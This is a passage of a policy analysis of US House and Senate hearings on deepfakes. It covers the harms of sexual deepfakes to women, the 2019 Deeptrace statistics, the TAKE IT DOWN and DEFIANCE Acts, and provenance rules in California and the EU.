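Mace asked every witness how to protect women and children from sexual deepfakes. Ibrahim called these "the main issue right now with generative AI", but his remedy is weakest against them. Gregory had already told the subcommittee that provenance and detection were less relevant to such deepfakes, because whether an image is real is "often beside the point". A woman whose colleagues have watched a fake sex video of her is humiliated even if they all knew it was fake.

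Overton gave the example of Nina Jankowicz, who had run a Homeland Security board on disinformation and found at least three deepfake sex videos of herself. She wrote that such videos serve to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women". The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub became a target after criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi on the BBC. People shared a deepfake sex video of her more than 40,000 times, and others published her address and threatened to rape and kill her. She stopped writing. Overton argued that abuse like this also drives women out of public life, and a label would not have prevented it.

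Many creators of sexual deepfakes already label them and are not trying to fool anyone. *Synthetic Media Policy* (Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, 2025) reports on a December 2024 meeting of experts, where one participant said that creators often describe the videos as deepfakes and share them on websites devoted to AI-made content.

Connolly's 96 percent figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, a study that contains similar evidence. The Dutch company Sensity published it in September 2019 under its earlier name, Deeptrace, so the figure was four years old at the hearing. Connolly did not name the study, but FedScoop's *AI deepfake detection requires NSF and DARPA funding and new legislation* attributed the number to Sensity.

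In data collected in June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos. Of these, 13,254 were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 95.8 percent of the total. So about 94 percent of the pornographic videos were on sites that people visited to watch fakes.

The method probably made the share of pornography look higher than it was. The researchers found the dedicated sites through Google and deepfake forums, and searched the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites mainly for the word "deepfake". On YouTube they counted videos from channels that specialised in deepfakes. This approach would miss deceptive political videos that nobody had labelled, as well as sexual videos shared privately. The count covered only videos, and it included two sites where some of the material may not have involved AI. It supports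 the claim that pornography dominated the deepfake videos people could easily find in 2019, but it provides little evidence about audio scams or still images in 2023.

Overton's written testimony cites newer figures from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, which found that pornography made up 98 percent of deepfake videos online and that women were the subjects of 99 percent of it. Home Security Heroes also counted 21,019 new pornographic deepfake videos in 2023, up from 3,725 the year before.

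Ibrahim mainly replied by proposing to trace images and take them down, which has the limits described above. A signed original might also help a victim whose employer believed that a fake was real. In his 2024 testimony, he cited a survey across ten countries in which 2.2 percent of people said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, then recommended provenance. But his examples were mostly about credit reports, insurance claims, product recalls and labels on AI images, and none dealt directly with those victims.

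The other witnesses offered remedies that do not depend on whether viewers are fooled. Doermann suggested searching for a person's face across videos and checking for consent before a video spreads, although he admitted this would be hard at scale. He also told Burlison that websites had little financial reason to remove material that brought them clicks. Ajder and colleagues had found that every dedicated deepfake pornography site they identified carried advertising. Gregory wanted platforms and search engines to take more responsibility, because anyone could find such videos by typing a public figure's name and "deepfakes", while victims had to track down each copy themselves. All three other witnesses also asked for new laws.

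## What became of the proposals in law

The hearing produced two sets of legal proposals. Mace, Connolly and most of the witnesses wanted redress for victims of sexual deepfakes, through criminal penalties, lawsuits or removal of the images. Ibrahim mainly wanted the government to encourage provenance. Congress has since passed a major law on redress but has done much less on provenance, where the strongest rules come from California and the European Union.

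### Redress at the hearing

Section 6851 of title 15 of the US Code lets people sue over intimate images shared without their consent. Congress created this right in its 2022 renewal of the Violence Against Women Act. Mace read the section as covering only real images and saw "a huge gap in law". Timmons, who put the damages at $150,000, asked whether a victim could use it against a deepfake anyway. Overton replied that there was an argument for doing so, but that it might fail. He said nearly all states had revenge porn laws, but these didn't clearly cover deepfakes either, so victims like the New Jersey students often had no recourse.

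Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, had already introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which would make sharing such images a crime and let victims sue. Connolly was a co-sponsor. Overton called the bill "a good start" and said he wanted any law of this kind to include criminal and civil penalties, hold creators as well as distributors liable, and avoid a burdensome requirement to prove intent.

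Connolly thought the law would be harder to draft than it looked. He imagined a caricaturist using AI to show a politician as the emperor with no clothes. That would be political comment, but someone could use the same technology to put the politician in pornography. Overton thought the pornographic version would cross a legal line, though he agreed that the law had to be careful with satire and parody. Connolly added that public officials have to tolerate more than other people. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, they can win a defamation case only if the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

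Overton later told Timmons that courts accept disclosure rules much more readily than outright restrictions. A labelling rule still lets people publish, so it is more likely than a ban to survive a free-speech challenge. This favours Ibrahim's approach, but a label does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake. Overton had just told Connolly that deepfakes targeting women in politics were a problem even when disclosed.

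### Ibrahim's three requests

Ibrahim ended his opening statement with three suggestions for the government. He wanted it to educate the public, and thought hearings like this one helped. He said legislation "can be powerful" and gave examples that favoured transparency: the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year; the Deepfake Task Force Act; section 4.5 of President Biden's executive order on AI; and measures in the UK and EU. He also suggested that agencies attach Content Credentials to their own communications so that fakes would be less likely to deceive constituents. He said this could also reduce the government's costs and fraud, as it had for businesses.

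Ibrahim named no pending bill for the subcommittee to pass and did not say whether any of the rules he suggested should be compulsory. He came closer to a legal proposal when Mace asked about gaps in the law, and he encouraged Congress to examine how generators could "pre-mark" their output.

Three weeks later, he made the requests more specific in his written statement to a Senate forum, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He asked the government to adopt the C2PA standard early. He named the National Science Foundation and the Department of Education among the agencies that could fund research on explaining credentials, and suggested adding the findings to curricula. He did not ask for a law to stop social media platforms from stripping provenance records.

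### The subcommittee returns to deepfakes

The same subcommittee held another hearing on 12 March 2024, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024). Weeks earlier, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift had received more than 45 million views on X. The first witness was Dorota Mani, whose daughter was one of the New Jersey students Mace had mentioned in November. Mani said the school had suspended only one boy, for one day, and that people had repeatedly told her nothing could be done.

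Mace had filed a bill the week before to make deepfakes of real people a federal crime. In her opening statement, she described it as part of her work on sexual offences, including secret recordings. She had also co-sponsored a bill by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, that would let victims sue. Mace therefore now objected to the 2022 law both because it covered only real images and because it created no crime.

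Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, said victims needed more than a right to sue because lawsuits are expensive and many perpetrators have too little money to pay damages. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade association, emphasised enforcing existing laws but agreed that they had gaps, especially for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He also warned that a poorly drafted law could let an offender escape on constitutional grounds. Waldman was less worried about this, saying that the supreme courts of Minnesota and Illinois had upheld state laws against sharing intimate images without consent.

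Provenance came up only briefly. Timmons asked Szabo whether he knew "the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity that Adobe has founded". Timmons wanted a way to find out who had made a deepfake, which a C2PA record often cannot show. Szabo said he knew of the coalition, then talked about tracing people through IP addresses. Neither Ibrahim's name nor Truepic's appears in the transcript.

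### Ibrahim's requests a year later

On 19 November 2024, Ibrahim testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee about AI-enabled fraud. Education was still his first request, but he now put more emphasis on financial support. He asked Congress to support research institutions studying provenance. In written answers to Senator Maria Cantwell, he also suggested public awareness campaigns for particular industries, and grants or tax incentives for companies investing in fraud prevention. He said such incentives would work "without imposing new mandates or regulatory burdens".

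He also expanded on his idea that the government should use the technology itself. Congress could fund agencies such as the Small Business Administration, which backs loans, and FEMA, which provides disaster aid, to adopt the fraud-prevention tools it recommended to companies. These agencies do similar work to the lenders and insurers Truepic wanted as customers. The plan could reduce fraud, but it would also create government customers for Truepic and its competitors.

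Senator Ben Ray Luján pressed Ibrahim on what should be voluntary. Ibrahim repeated that credentials on real photographs should be optional, but said generative AI needed a "slightly different approach", with the platforms building provenance into every output. This was clearer than anything he had told the House, although he still did not say the law should require platforms to do so.

Luján then asked in writing whether social media companies should have to display the credentials attached to content. Ibrahim replied that it was "essential" for platforms to pass the information on, but did not say whether this should be mandatory. Consumer Reports, which had also testified, supported a mandate in its answer to the same question.

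Ibrahim had told the Senate hearing that consumer platforms such as dating and home-rental sites had neither the financial incentives nor the consequences that would push them to be more transparent. If so, encouragement alone may not change much. However, he said that LinkedIn, Meta's sites, YouTube and, he believed, TikTok had begun to implement the standard to varying degrees.

When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about international cooperation, Ibrahim suggested that the G7 and G20 agree on best practices. He thought the EU's AI Act might go "too far for the American audience". He also proposed that social media companies use their algorithms to show people more transparent content "without suppressing anything else". Avoiding suppression is difficult in a ranked feed, because moving some posts up moves others down.

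### The new law on sexual deepfakes

Mani also testified at the Senate hearing and urged senators to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill led by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. She described a Texas family that had spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove images of their daughter. She said the company acted within 24 hours once Cruz contacted it personally.

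President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The Act also covers threats to publish such images.

Its other main part applies to websites and apps that host users' content. Once a victim sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up this process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these rules and can seek civil penalties from companies that break them.

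The Act meets only some of Overton's conditions. It punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes but not those who only make them, and it gives victims no new right to sue. Its test for intent is fairly generous to victims, since prosecutors in cases with adult victims can show either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it.

It also partly answers Connolly. The offence covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, and for images of adults it excludes matters of public concern. It would therefore not cover a cartoonish naked emperor. A photorealistic one is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the political point made it a matter of public concern.

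The removal rule has drawn more criticism than the criminal offence. In November 2024 the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, joined Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in urging Congress to pass the bill. The Initiative later warned that people could misuse the removal process by filing false complaints. A platform with a 48-hour deadline has good reason to remove material before checking whether the complaint is valid.

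Enforcement also depends on the FTC, a small agency. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told the Senate hearing that it had the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff for all its consumer protection and competition work, down from 1,746 in 1979.

The civil remedy has moved more slowly. The DEFIANCE Act, which Ocasio-Cortez sponsored in the House, would amend section 6851, the provision Mace had been reading on the day of the November 2023 hearing. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, and it then needed a House vote.

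The version that the Senate passed in 2024 allowed an image to count as a forgery even if a label or the surrounding context made clear that it was not authentic. So somebody who posted a sexual deepfake could not escape liability by attaching a Content Credential that identified it as AI-made.

Morelle's bill and Mace's criminal bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act put into law much of what they had proposed on criminal penalties.

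### Rules on provenance

The American examples Ibrahim cited have had mixed results. Senators introduced one of them, the Deepfake Task Force Act, in 2021. It would have set up a federal task force on deepfakes and provenance, but it never became law.

The defence legislation produced a more concrete result. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2024, signed in December 2023, required the Pentagon's media agency to create a course on digital provenance and run a pilot on some of the department's own content. Ibrahim had not said which defence provision he meant, but this is the closest Congress has come to his request that the government use the technology itself, although it is still a pilot in one department.

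Section 4.5 of Biden's executive order was broader, requiring the Commerce Department to study ways of authenticating content, tracking its provenance, labelling AI output and detecting fakes. Guidance for federal agencies on labelling and authenticating their own content was meant to follow. Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had completed the study and published it in November 2024 as *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4). The report surveys provenance records, watermarks and detection, and finds that no single technique is sufficient. System designers can still use it, but it is not binding. The revocation removed the order's instruction to authenticate official content.

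The COPIED Act would go further than Ibrahim requested. Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the November 2024 hearing, said it would fund research on detecting synthetic content and create enforceable rules against manipulating labels. Those rules would address Ibrahim's complaint about platforms that strip provenance records. Senators reintroduced the bill in April 2025, but it has not become law.

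California has gone furthest in the United States. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. The state later postponed the start date from January to 2 August 2026 and extended the law to other parts of the chain:

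- From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find in content and must not knowingly strip it.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of new phones and cameras must offer a hidden disclosure in the content their devices capture, and turn it on by default.

The rule for platforms addresses Ibrahim's complaint about stripped records, but the rule for cameras departs from his advice to the Senate forum that credentials on real photographs should not be "the default". Californians will be able to turn the disclosure off, but many people never change their settings. A default will probably produce far more signed photographs than an optional secure mode would, including photographs by people who haven't thought about whether they want a record.

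In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be as interoperable and robust as is technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, except when the use is personal and non-professional. Creators of satire and art must also disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, although EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market a short extension for the marking requirement.

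Article 50 turns Ibrahim's preference for marking content at the moment of generation into a legal duty. It does not require C2PA's standard in particular, and it has no equivalent of California's rule for cameras.

### Whether the testimony had any influence

No statute, bill or later official report appears to cite Ibrahim's House testimony. The clearest sign that anyone in government took it up is the House Oversight Committee's press release from the day after the hearing, which quoted Ibrahim in support of one of its main conclusions, that authenticating provenance "can help maintain public confidence". But Mace had praised voluntary provenance standards in her opening statement, before Ibrahim spoke, so the committee may have invited him because it liked the idea.

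Ibrahim's testimony may have influenced Timmons, who heard him describe C2PA in November and asked about it by name in March. However, Timmons associated it with Adobe, whose general counsel was due to testify at the original October hearing, so Timmons could have learned about it elsewhere.

Mace's criminal bill has even less connection to Ibrahim. She had noticed the gap in section 6851 before she asked the witnesses about it. In March she said her own recent experiences had taught her a lot about the weakness of the law "in the last hundred days or so," a period that began after the November hearing.

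The Senate invitations are also weak evidence. The footnotes in Ibrahim's forum statement show that he consulted several of his sources on 3 November 2023, five days before he testified to the House. He may have gathered them for his House testimony and reused them, but the dates don't support the idea that his House appearance led to the forum.

The forum may have mattered more. It was one of a series that led to a bipartisan Senate roadmap on AI in May 2024, which encouraged committees to look at provenance for both synthetic and authentic content. Ibrahim cited the roadmap when he asked senators to consider provenance that November, so he was relying partly on the product of a process to which he and many others had contributed.

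The campaign for redress has much better documented links to legislation. At the March hearing, Morelle thanked the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative for helping to draft his bill. Mary Anne Franks, the group's president, and Waldman had co-written a 2019 article on deepfakes and free speech, which Overton cited in his written testimony. Overton recommended Franks's work to Connolly at the first hearing, Waldman testified at the second, and Franks submitted a statement for its record. Franks also signed the November 2024 letter supporting the TAKE IT DOWN Act. There is no comparable record of a legislator crediting Ibrahim with any part of a bill.

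The European rules cannot have come from Ibrahim's testimony, because the European Commission had proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes two years earlier, in 2021. He cited the EU's work to the subcommittee as an example to follow. California's lawmakers took a similar position to his on marking AI output, but that does not show that they got the idea from him.
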